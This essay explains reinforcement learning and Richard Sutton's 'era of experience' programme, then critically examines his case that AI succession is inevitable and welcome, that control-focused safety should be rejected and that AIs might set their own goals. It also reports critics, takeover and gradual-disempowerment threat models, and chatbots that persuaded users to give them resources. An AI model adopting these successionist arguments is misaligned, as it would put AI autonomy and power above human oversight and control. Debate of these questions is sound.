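# How reinforcement-learning pioneers who favour learning from experience view AI danger

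## Learning from experience and the researchers who champion it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. The machine is usually called an "agent", and the reward is a number that it receives at each step and that training pushes it to accumulate. Animal trainers have relied on the same idea for thousands of years, as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025) pointed out when it gave Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Alan Turing proposed teaching machines with rewards and punishments in 1950, and later that decade Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that improved by playing against itself. Little progress followed until the early 1980s, when Barto and his doctoral student Sutton began turning RL into a general theory.

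Sutton and several colleagues now argue that the next generation of AI has to learn mostly from its own experience, and Sutton regards language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, as a dead end. Researchers who favour learning from experience disagree widely about whether the AI they want to build is dangerous.

### The loop and the value function

In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton described an agent's experience as a stream of sensation, action and reward that repeats throughout its life. He defined intelligence as changing the actions to get more reward. Whoever sets the problem decides what counts as reward. For a chess program it is winning, and for a squirrel it might involve nuts.

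The formal version is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. The environment responds, partly at random, with a new state and a reward, and the agent aims for the largest total reward in the long run. The older theory of these processes assumed that the agent knows the odds of every outcome beforehand. RL drops that assumption, so the agent has to find out what its actions do by taking them.

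Delayed rewards make it hard to tell which actions earned them. A chess player gets one reward, at the end of the game (say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss), and by then perhaps forty moves could deserve the credit. The standard remedy is a value function, a learned prediction of future reward. As the game goes on, the agent can learn from changes in this prediction, long before the real reward arrives.

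Suppose the value function puts a player's chance of winning at 0.5. The player takes a bishop, and the estimate for the new position is 0.7. The temporal difference method, which Barto and Sutton developed, compares the two:

error = reward + V(new position) − V(old position) = 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2

The reward is zero because the game is still going. The agent uses the 0.2 error in two ways. It becomes more likely to repeat the move that won the bishop, and it raises its estimate of the old position a little (to 0.52, if it corrects a tenth of the error each time), since that position was evidently better than it looked. If the bishop was bait, the estimate drops a few moves later, and over many games the agent learns to lower its estimate right after the capture too. Sutton thinks a person building a company over ten years relies on the same mechanism, in which each sign of progress raises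 the expected payoff and that rise rewards the step that caused it. For streams of experience that never end, designers usually multiply the new estimate by a factor slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less and the total stays finite.

The value function is one of four parts in what Sutton calls the common model of an agent. The others are the policy, which picks the action, perception, which works out what state the agent is in, and the transition model, or world model, which predicts what the agent's actions will lead to. The agent learns its world model from everything it senses, and reward is only a small part of that. This is Sutton's answer to the worry that a single number carries too little information to learn much from.

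### Language models and continual learning

A language model gets most of its knowledge from text rather than from its own experience. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, describes two phases of training. In pretraining, the network learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. In post-training, people rate its answers, sometimes with a plain thumbs up or thumbs down, and an RL algorithm makes the well-rated kinds of answer more common. Much of the reward is therefore human opinion. By April 2025, when David Silver and Richard Sutton published *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, developers were also training models on the results of running code the models wrote.

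Sutton distinguishes language models from agents with a world model by what they learn to predict. A language model learns from examples of what people did in given situations, so it can predict what a person would say. An agent with a world model predicts what will happen, and what happens next shows whether the prediction was right.

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Once a language model goes into service, its weights stay fixed, so this kind of learning stops. The model can still use what a user tells it, because that text goes into its context window, the material it works from in a given conversation, and some products save notes between conversations. When Sonya Huang of the investment firm Sequoia Capital raised those features with Sutton in the firm's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he replied, "Their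 weights never change."

Continual learning means changing what the network stores throughout its use, with no separate training phase. Sutton finds the term slightly silly, since animals and people have never learned any other way. It is hard for neural networks because training on something new tends to damage what they have already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this problem is "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his group. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* is less strict about how an agent should learn than Sutton is in interviews. A footnote allows an RL agent to adapt by any means, including in its context with the weights unchanged.

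Some researchers who work on language models see the same gap. *Experience Scaling* (2025), a proposal for letting such models improve after release, observes that developers do not use most of the data from their models' interactions with the world.

### The big world hypothesis

In a 2024 paper, Sutton and Khurram Javed, a former student of his at the University of Alberta, used what they call the big world hypothesis to explain why a network can't be taught everything before release. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, quotes their one-sentence version, that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Javed had made the point more strongly in a 2023 talk. According to the summary in the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *AI Seminar Series 2023*, such an agent could not represent the best value function and policy even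 with infinite data, because it lacks the capacity to store them.

Sutton supports the hypothesis by arguing that the world contains many other agents, each about as complicated as the one doing the learning, so the world must be far more complicated than any single agent. Every agent therefore has to rely on crude approximations, and the best approximation depends on the part of the world the agent is in. When the agent moves or its surroundings change, it has to learn again. When Patel raised the case of a new employee, who becomes useful by learning clients' preferences and how the company works, Sutton took it as support for the hypothesis because nobody could have taught the employee all of that in advance.

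Huang objected that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed asked in reply how many engineers it took to build the simulator and to fix it each time it didn't match reality. He accepts simulators but wants the agent to build its own from experience, so that it can correct them when they are wrong.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, gave the hypothesis a mathematical form. Earlier work had capped the agent's memory or computing power, but they treated the agent as a program running inside its environment, much as a pattern of cells can act as a computer inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white squares that update by fixed rules. Such an agent is always smaller than the world, however much hardware it gets. They then scored agents on "interactivity", roughly how far an agent's behaviour keeps getting more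 complex while staying predictable from its own past, and proved that any agent that stops learning scores lower than it could have. The score favours continued learning by design, so the theorem makes the idea precise but doesn't show whether real problems are like this. In their test task, deep nonlinear networks, the family that includes language models, struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks, which are much simpler, improved as they grew.

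*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with a rival, the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that AI models converge on a shared representation of the reality behind their data. If that is true, an agent with rich enough training could cope when deployed in the real world. According to the thesis, much historic work leans towards the big world hypothesis and much recent work towards the platonic one, mostly implicitly.

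### The era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a preprint of a chapter for an MIT Press book, is the programme's best-known manifesto. Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into periods. In the era of simulation, RL agents mastered games with closed rules and exact rewards, such as Go and StarCraft, but these methods did not carry over to the messier real world. In the era of human data, systems trained on text, demonstrations and ratings that people produced could handle a wide range of tasks but, in their view, lost the ability to discover things for themselves. They expect the coming era to combine that breadth with self-discovery, and they offer AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems, as an early sign. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and went on to generate a hundred million more by trial and error against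 a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton expect agents of the new era to differ from language models in four respects, beginning with streams. A chatbot handles short episodes in which it answers a question, perhaps after using some tools, and carries little or nothing over to the next. Silver and Sutton want an agent to have one continuous stream of experience, lasting months or years, in which a step that is useless or even harmful today can still help later. A health assistant connected to someone's wearable devices could follow that person's sleep and activity for months and adjust its advice to the trends.

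Silver and Sutton's agents would also act and observe through more than text, a channel that people made for their own convenience. The agents would run code, operate a computer through the same screen and controls that a person uses, and reach the physical world through digital connections, for example by steering a telescope or a laboratory's robotic arm.

The change to rewards matters most for later arguments about safety. In the usual post-training of a language model, a rater judges an answer before anybody has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement, and they think it limits performance because the agent can't find a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Kahn illustrates this with move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Human raters would probably have trained AlphaGo not to play it, since the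 expert commentators were sure it was a mistake, but the move helped to win the game.

A grounded reward, by contrast, comes from events in the environment, such as a resting heart rate, an exam result, the tensile strength of a new material or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. People can still supply a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was good, whereas an expert who approves the cake after only reading the recipe is prejudging it. To keep such agents useful to particular users, Silver and Sutton sketch a reward with two levels. A user names a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network turns it into a mixture of heart rate, sleep and step counts for the agent to maximize. The mixture is then adjusted according to how satisfied the user is. They hope that a small amount of human feedback could steer a large amount of learning that no human supervises.

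Silver and Sutton turn last to planning. Current models reason in human language, often after training on human examples of reasoning. Silver and Sutton suspect that better languages of thought exist and that models also pick up human mistakes when they learn to reason as humans do. An agent that learned to reason from the thinking of 5,000 years ago, they say, might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. They propose that agents plan with a world model. Before recommending a gym, the health assistant would predict how the advice would affect the user's heart rate and sleep. Afterwards it would compare the prediction with what happened and correct the model. Near the end, they accept that such agents will increase certain safety risks, and they suggest how learning from experience might reduce others.

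### The people and their companies

Andrew Barto joined the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1977, supervised Sutton's doctorate there and is now professor emeritus. He and Sutton wrote *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998), which is still the standard textbook and has more than 75,000 citations. They shared the 2024 Turing Award, a $1 million prize that ACM announced in March 2025.

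Richard Sutton has taught at the University of Alberta since 2003. He worked at DeepMind from 2017 to 2023 and then at Keen Technologies, the company of virtual-reality pioneer John Carmack. In July 2026 he and Javed left Keen to found Oak Lab, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. He did not disagree with Keen about RL, but he now calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and wants to rework it from the foundations. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the long-range goal as an agent with a trillion parameters (weights) that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a few light bulbs. Oak Lab's algorithms learn from each moment as it passes, without storing or replaying data.

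David Silver, another former student of Sutton's, led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. He was central to AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games before it beat Lee Sedol, and to AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero played Go better than AlphaGo and reached superhuman level in chess and shogi. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London, which aims to use reinforcement learning to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people in nearly every field.

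Investors have backed the idea. Kahn's follow-up, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026), reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round in April, a record for a European seed round, at a valuation of $5 billion. The UK's state-owned British Business Bank invested $20 million, and Nvidia, Google and Sequoia also took part.

### What they do not share

Barto, Sutton and Silver share a set of methods, and Sutton and Silver also share a research programme, but this does not give them a common view of danger. RL researchers disagree about alignment, control-focused safety and AI succession. Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people want. Control-focused safety means trying to reduce the danger by fixing an AI's goals, limiting its freedom or restricting who may build it. AI succession is the passing of power and leadership from humans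 to AI, or to people whose abilities AI has enhanced. Sutton expects succession, thinks people should welcome it, and rejects control-focused safety work. Other researchers who helped to build the same methods fear that humans will lose control of the systems those methods produce.

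## Sutton's case that succession to AI is inevitable and should be welcomed

Sutton could be right that succession is coming and wrong that people should welcome it, so each claim needs its own argument. He gave the clearest version of the forecast to Patel in September 2025, in four steps:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
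2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton said these four points together make succession "sort of inevitable". Patel agreed with all four and moved on to what succession might look like, so nobody in the interview challenged them.

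### Does the forecast hold up?

The claim about authority is hard to fault as a description of the world today, but the forecast also requires that disunity last until AI overtakes people, and that general disunity rule out agreement on AI in particular. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons while they disagreed about almost everything else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to take over by default, told the podcast interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that he gives odds of roughly 25–30% to a better future in which countries make agreements on AI development and enforce them by verifying hardware. So a pessimist sees a fair chance of the kind of coordination that Sutton leaves out. But in Kokotajlo's better future, a handful of superintelligent systems still control nearly everything, though people have chosen the systems' values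 democratically. This supports Sutton's case, since coordination might do more to change the terms of succession than to prevent it.

Sutton claims that researchers will eventually work out intelligence, and the word "eventually" makes the claim hard to refute. In a Singapore lecture in June 2025 he likened AI development to a marathon and suggested that superintelligent agents would take several decades, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). His claim is stronger than his forecast of succession requires, because people can build a machine that outdoes them without understanding how it does so. AlphaZero's engineers understood its learning rule, but they didn't need to know why it preferred one move to another. This makes the forecast easier to defend but weakens Sutton's case for welcoming succession, which relies on people understanding what they have made.

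Few people dispute that progress would continue past human level. Patel reminded Sutton that Go programs kept improving after they beat the champion. Intelligence may have a ceiling, but it would be a strange coincidence if that ceiling were exactly at human level, since human brains have to be small enough to fit through the birth canal.

Sutton's case depends almost entirely on the remaining claim, that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. Without it, superintelligent machines could exist for centuries while people still owned them and gave them orders. Sutton stated the claim in one sentence and did not argue for it.

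Other people have explained how power could pass to AI. The simplest argument is that humans run the planet, and gorillas don't, because humans are more intelligent. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic, describes a more detailed mechanism, which he calls gradual disempowerment. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that competition could cause people to lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully followed the goals of whoever operates it. Companies would stop hiring people because next year's AI workers will be better. Employees, he says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, would spend more and more of the day accepting suggestions from a charming and reliable assistant. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at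 70–80%, but he denies that the drift of power to AI is inevitable. He wants people to track AI's influence, regulate it, strengthen their own ability to organize and learn how to steer their civilization.

Within a single species, the link between intelligence and power is much looser. Sutton complained to Patel that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. The few who do have influence got it through elections, armies, inheritance and money, and they are generally not the most intelligent people alive. A superintelligent AI would start out with no vote, army or money. People would have to hand these over or fail to stop the AI from taking them, though it might be very good at getting them to do so.

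Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, written for the Schwartz Reisman Institute, reports an objection put to Sutton at a 2023 conference session in Toronto. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, said there are virtually no cases in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The dodo is an awkward case for this view, though the sailors who reached its island had not set out to exterminate it. The objection also addresses only extinction, and AI could gain power without killing anyone. An article in Noema also argues that even a superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints before causing human extinction, and that each would give people some warning. Sutton replied to Agüera y Arcas that he wants to find approaches that avoid dominance. That is a decent aim, but it seems hard to reconcile with his prediction that the most intelligent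 things will end up with the power.

An AI also needs a goal before it will gather resources to achieve it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists what she sees as holes in the argument that AI threatens human existence. Her outline of that argument starts with the premise that superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed. Sutton doesn't have to argue for this premise because he defines intelligence that way. He told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that a system without one is merely "a behaving system". So the forecast is strongest for the reward-seeking agents he wants to build.

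Even if all four steps are true, inevitability is a strong conclusion to draw from them. Rifat's list of takeaways and points of agreement from the Toronto session, where Sutton was one of the two main speakers, includes the observations that technology only appears to move along an inevitable path, that history is full of unforeseen downturns, and that individual decisions can matter. If people can't prevent succession, urging them not to resist it makes sense only if resistance could change something else, such as how violent the transition is.

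Sutton also allows that the successors might be augmented humans. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), doubts that this option would last. He says people have never merged with their tools, and that surgeons could implant swords in people's arms but it would be a terrible idea. To merge with AI, he argues, a person would have to rewire every part of the brain until it was unclear in what sense it was still theirs. He also cites chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If chess is a fair guide, augmented humans would be a temporary stage, and Sutton's forecast would amount to succession by AI.

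Sutton's four steps make a good case that power will drift towards AI unless people organize to stop it, but they don't show that organizing would fail.

### Sutton's reasons for welcoming it

None of the steps implies that succession will be good, and Sutton told Patel that it could turn out well or badly. He still encourages people to think positively about it. He argues that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to think better, so understanding intelligence would be a triumph for both science and the humanities.

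He then asks his listeners to take the universe's point of view instead of the human one. He describes four great stages, in which dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed entities. Sutton stresses the difference between replication and design. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents can produce an intelligent child, for example, while knowing nothing about intelligence. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it in different ways and at different speeds. Once AIs can design other AIs, design might replace replication entirely.

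Sutton now makes this case regularly in his public talks. His first large talk after the Turing Award was *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), and in Singapore he predicted that AI would be an "unalloyed good". In *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) described AI as the next big step in the development of the universe, to be embraced with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, holds a similar view. In The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, a podcast interview, he calls humanity a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that build their own successors, and thinks that wasting the chance of a far more diverse future would be a greater tragedy than losing the human species.

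Sutton's stages are fine as natural history, if selective (the first cells with a nucleus might deserve a place, and so might language). But coming later doesn't make something better, since some stars end as black holes. The universe also has no preferences, so a person who takes its point of view has to supply the values. Sutton seems to value how interesting things are. An October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, reports that Sutton said humans are the most interesting part of the universe at the moment but might not always be. Someone who values human lives for other reasons has no cause to accept that ranking.

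The claim that designers understand what they design is true of bridges, but it is harder to apply to the kind of agent Sutton wants, which would learn continually from its own experience. People would design its learning rule, but its mind, like a child's, would be full of things that no designer put there.

### From *Mind Children* to *AI Succession*

Sutton also uses an older comparison, calling AIs humanity's offspring. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published a book called *Mind Children* in 1988. He has said that he is less alarmed than many people because he regards future machines as our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". Jan Kulveit's critical essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes this beside Sutton's remark that people do not treat their children "as machines that must be controlled". Sutton added that parents guide and teach their children,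 who grow into their own beings. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, places Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil in a techno-utopian tradition that sees the body as imperfect and expects technology to free the mind from it.

In a 2015 talk, Sutton asked whether, if everything failed and AI killed us all, it would be so bad that humans were "not the final form of intelligent life in the universe". At the Toronto session in 2023, he said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that some AIs, though not things like self-driving cars, might be more like citizens than tools. He also said that people should celebrate AI's achievements as an extension of their own civilization's progress. That July, in the talk *AI Succession*, he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". When a journalist followed up for Jacobin's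 *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Sutton answered that biological extinction was not the point, because human understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans".

Sutton was gentler with Patel, saying that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and take pride in them or to see them as alien and be horrified. He found it curious that such a strong feeling could be a choice.

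He gave two more reasons for openness. The first is that the human record is "pretty bad". He said it may be the best there has been but is far from perfect, and that people who think so have less reason to fear change. The second is that people should not feel entitled to always get their way because humans were here first. He doubts that one species on one planet should expect much control over the long-term future, and thinks people should work on their own lives and families, where they have real control. Insisting that the whole future go a certain way is "kind of aggressive", he said, and leads to conflict with people who want it to go another way.

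This warning is one of his better points, but it applies to him too. A person who builds superintelligence and expects it to inherit the world is also choosing a future for everyone else, and some of those people will object. Sutton could say that he is only forecasting, but then his warning about entitlement would be pointless, because nobody's wishes would affect the outcome.

### Is kinship enough?

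Patel's main objection was that kinship with humans doesn't make a successor acceptable. Nazis were human, but people would still worry about handing over power if they learned that the next generation would be Nazis. The worry grows when the new power arrives quickly and belongs to entities that people don't fully understand.

Sutton replied that most people already have no control over the powerful, and that a person's attitude depends a lot on how they feel about change. Neither remark addresses the objection, which was about which successor people would get. Patel tried again with the Russian Revolution, arguing that a Russian in the 1900s could have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and still have wanted to know what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it. Sutton accepted that people should try to make the future good, then returned to entitlement and the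 limits of human control.

Patel and Sutton came closer to agreement when they discussed parenting. Patel granted that parents shouldn't plan for a son to become president, but said they do try to raise children who are honest and refuse to do harm, and suggested the same for AI. Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel said there probably aren't, but that people can still give children a good education. Sutton then more or less agreed that people might pass on general principles, though he expects the children to develop values that seem strange to their parents.

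Sutton's comparison of AIs to children has implications he doesn't usually draw. He asked a Wall Street Journal writer whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing. Hardly any parent would. But parents spend nearly two decades shaping a child before it has much power, the child starts with the same evolved emotions as they have, and the police can step in if it grows up violent. None of this is automatically true of an AI. The philosopher John Danaher also describes artificial beings as offspring, but he doesn't draw Sutton's conclusion. *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that making such beings could give people's lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after people die. A parent can want those lives to continue without wanting to be displaced by them.

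Inevitability also doesn't make something good. In the comments on Kulveit's essay, one reader compared how people cope with AI risk to how they cope with death. Some accept death, some avoid the subject, and some decide that it is natural and gives life its meaning. Death is about as inevitable as anything, but many people still think it is bad and pay doctors to delay it.

Kulveit calls the slide from one claim to the other a motte-and-bailey, in which a person advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. Here the bold claim is that the forms of succession likely to happen if nobody intervenes are good, and the modest claim is that some form may happen one day and might even be desirable. Sutton's statements cover both, since in Singapore he predicted that succession would be entirely good, and three months later he told Patel that outcomes could be good or bad.

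### Could succession be voluntary?

Near the end of the interview, Sutton added the condition that if there is change, people should want it to be "voluntary rather than imposed", which he called very important. He did not say who would have to agree, or how.

Consent to succession can't mean that everyone agrees, because some people will refuse. Kulveit thinks most will, since most humans want their own children to inherit the future. He thinks the main ways succession could come about are force and trickery. A collective decision would require a body that can speak for humanity, and Sutton's forecast begins with the claim that no such body exists. Consent also means little if succession is inevitable, because nobody then has the option of saying no.

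The remaining possibility is a great many private choices, such as a person buying an implant or a company replacing a department with software. Each choice could be voluntary, and the gradual disempowerment Duvenaud describes consists of such steps. But a worker who refuses an AI assistant may lose the job to one who accepts it, so people's options narrow as others choose, and no one ever agrees to the overall result. AI systems might also sway these choices in their own favour. Kulveit points to versions of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT 4o that persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. Consent obtained by a much cleverer system would be hard to trust.

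Sutton's best answer would probably be that succession is inevitable for the species but voluntary for each person, and that those who decline carry on as before with less influence. Alexander tells a similar optimistic story, in which AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while ordinary humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. Such a future might meet the condition, and would be a mild form of succession. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes this weaker view, which accepts AI dominance without human extinction, from the view that AI may acceptably destroy human civilization because that is the next step in evolution.

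Sutton has sometimes gone beyond endorsing the mild sort of succession. When the Wall Street Journal writer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he answered that nothing is sacred about human DNA, and that if humans really were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, he thought it would be OK. The question was hypothetical and his answer conditional, but the answer doesn't fit with a rule that change must not be imposed. The condition is also hard to imagine being met. The LessWrong essay asks why beings so advanced couldn't control everything else and leave humans alive, and if they could, it isn't clear what humans would be holding back.

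Kulveit suggests that humans are far from as wise as they could become, individually and together. They could work on that first, and a wiser humanity might decide after reflection to hand over to AI. This would satisfy the voluntariness condition better than anything Sutton has described. But it would take a long delay, which would need the kind of coordination that Sutton thinks does not exist and, as a champion of cooperation without central control, does not want.

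### Others who would accept replacement

Others also welcome succession, but for different reasons than Sutton's. The philosopher Derek Shiller's argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in *Bioethics*, does not depend on succession being inevitable. Shiller starts from the principle that if people can give future generations a significantly better world at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do it. He then assumes that people will soon be able to create artificial creatures with any physical and psychological traits they choose. Because those creatures could have better lives than humans do, Shiller concludes that people should engineer their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

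Critics can reject the principle or deny that extinction is a small loss, but the assumption about traits matters more for the comparison with Sutton. Shiller's argument works only if the designers decide what the creatures will be like, since otherwise nothing guarantees that they will have better lives. Sutton wants people to stop insisting on control over AI's goals, and beings that develop their own values could turn out happy or wretched. The two men reach similar conclusions from conflicting premises.

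Shiller's reasoning resembles what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit showed that if a population's value is the sum of its members' wellbeing, an enormous population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of very happy people. *Eigenism* (2026) describes an AI version, in which huge numbers of cheap, mildly contented digital minds outweigh human civilization, and answers it with the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value credits each member of a group with the average amount the group gains when that member joins, over every possible order of joining. If a job is worth 1 and any one of *n* identical agents could do it, the first to join adds 1 and the rest add nothing. Each agent is equally likely to be first, so each gets 1/*n*. The total is 1 however many agents there are, so making more copies adds no value.

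That blocks the flood of copies, but it protects humans only as long as they contribute something AI can't. If a superintelligence could do everything people do, the same arithmetic would count against people, unless their relationships with one another count as the contribution. This seems to be the intent of *Eigenism*'s requirement that wellbeing be connected before it carries moral weight.

Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, wants AI to become a "worthy successor", with more intelligence and a greater ability to survive than all of humanity, and for that reason more moral value. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts him among the more nuanced successionists because he explicitly opposes human torment and destruction, but notes that his position still allows digital species to replace humanity. At the extreme end it places Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to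 found a religion that would worship an AI godhead. Sutton was the second guest in Faggella's series on the subject, in the August 2024 episode *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. The word "worthy" at least implies that some successors would not qualify, whereas Sutton's stages of the universe include no such test. But it is doubtful that moral value follows from capability and survival, since locusts survive very well without seeming to have much moral value.

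The economist Robin Hanson also thinks of AIs as descendants, and in a podcast from the research firm Info-Tech he treats the replacement of humans as a possible part of civilization's natural evolution. This view has some merit, because people already accept that their great-grandchildren will overrule them. Barnett makes a more limited claim in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. He says that even unaligned AIs will probably be conscious and share human moral concepts, so he would happily give them some control of the future, as he would human children. Barnett's position is much easier to accept than Sutton's because he would give AIs only some control, but much of it depends on a prediction about AIs that he considers only probable.

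### The critics' case

Alexander is a useful critic because he can imagine a succession to AI that he would call basically fine. The successors would have to be conscious, since a universe without consciousness might be a total loss, and nobody knows whether all intelligence is conscious or only a small subset of it. He would also prefer many distinct individuals to a hive mind, and he hopes for art, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these would arise anyway, because any ambitious agent needs physics. Others might not, since music, for example, may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work. Alexander fears that training an AI ruthlessly for a specific goal could remove such things. These concerns apply directly to Sutton's successors, which would be agents that learn to maximize reward. Sutton's account of the stages of the universe doesn't cover whether designed entities feel or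 enjoy anything.

Even if the successors have all of these qualities, Alexander still has a reservation. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than people and presumably just as conscious. He bets that even Larry Page, the Google co-founder who once accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for favouring humans, would want to fight them. He also argues that Native Americans who did not want English colonists to wipe them out were not racists. Alexander bases his objection on the right to life, liberty and property, and he would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not want to take over by force. This test is nearly the same as Sutton's condition that succession be voluntary. They disagree about what to do, because Alexander thinks that AIs of the acceptable kind won't appear by default and that people have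 to work to make them.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, told Jacobin that what Page and Sutton want is "playing dice with humanity's future". He said it should be a crime to try to build AI systems that could overpower people and are designed to have their own self-interest.

Kulveit's essay is mostly about why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. He argues that people who build AI know the arguments that it could end badly, but also want to see themselves as heroes. An idea that makes the replacement of humanity seem noble or inevitable relieves the discomfort of that conflict. Such an idea can draw on familiar ones, including disgust at human cruelty, the fight against prejudice, the love of progress and the picture of AIs as our children. Kulveit advises people to be suspicious of any surprisingly neat resolution that makes the believer a hero. He thinks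 successionism is false and dangerous, but leaves most of the direct arguments against it to an appendix.

One commenter objected that this is close to an ad hominem, and that the same argument could be made about people who fear AI, who may enjoy feeling that they know a high-stakes secret. Kulveit conceded that belief in AI risk is an interesting case too, but replied that ethics is hard enough for people to find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that close to zero philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he has in mind. Shiller, a professional philosopher, has defended replacement in print, but one paper doesn't show that the view has wide support.

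The dates are a problem for the essay as an account of Sutton. In 2015, years before chatbots made the danger a common worry, he was already asking whether it would be so bad for humans not to be the final form of intelligence. But the builders' discomfort could be older than that, and Sutton had been building learning machines since about 1980. Even so, a motive for believing something is not evidence that it is false. Sutton's argument is weak whatever his motive, because it depends on intelligence bringing power and on the result being good, and he has asserted both far more often than he has argued for them.

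## Sutton's case for decentralized cooperation instead of control

Separately from his forecast of succession, Sutton argues that people should live alongside powerful AIs through what he calls decentralized cooperation, in which many agents with different goals work together by choice and no central authority sets their goals. He made this argument at the Toronto session in 2023 and again in Singapore, Shanghai and Los Angeles.

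Sutton's argument starts from the fact that people with different goals manage to live side by side, even though they reconcile their differences imperfectly. Economies and markets even depend on those differences, because a dentist and a baker with identical wants and skills would have nothing to trade. Sutton thinks AIs could fit in the same way, so their goals needn't match people's exactly. Rifat reports that Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and that he asked who would have the authority to define them. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that, in Shanghai, he recommended decentralized cooperation as more robust than a common purpose.

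In Singapore, Sutton called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world" and said that centralized control would stifle it. He also doubts the motives of many people who call for control. He blames the dangers of AI on people. Someone who grows up where it isn't rational to cooperate won't cooperate, he said, and he expects the same of AIs. NUS News quotes him as proposing to leave AIs alone and "change the world in which they live" so that they find cooperation natural.

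The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of centralized control of AI* reports that, at a conference in Edmonton, Sutton also argued for decentralized cooperation among researchers pursuing their own AI goals. The Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded in 2023, will give away all its research so that no country can dominate it. This is an attractive way to run science, but it's a different proposal, because free sharing of results between scientists in rival countries is little evidence of how a superintelligent agent would treat any of them.

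### Citizens or tools

Besides objecting to treating powerful AIs as slaves, Sutton told the Toronto audience that people commonly and unnecessarily presume that letting AIs set their own goals would be catastrophic. He also saw a practical reason to treat some AIs as citizens, since those held in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as successors. He doesn't regard the question as remote, because he expects people to enhance themselves with technology, and somebody will have to decide how much freedom they have.

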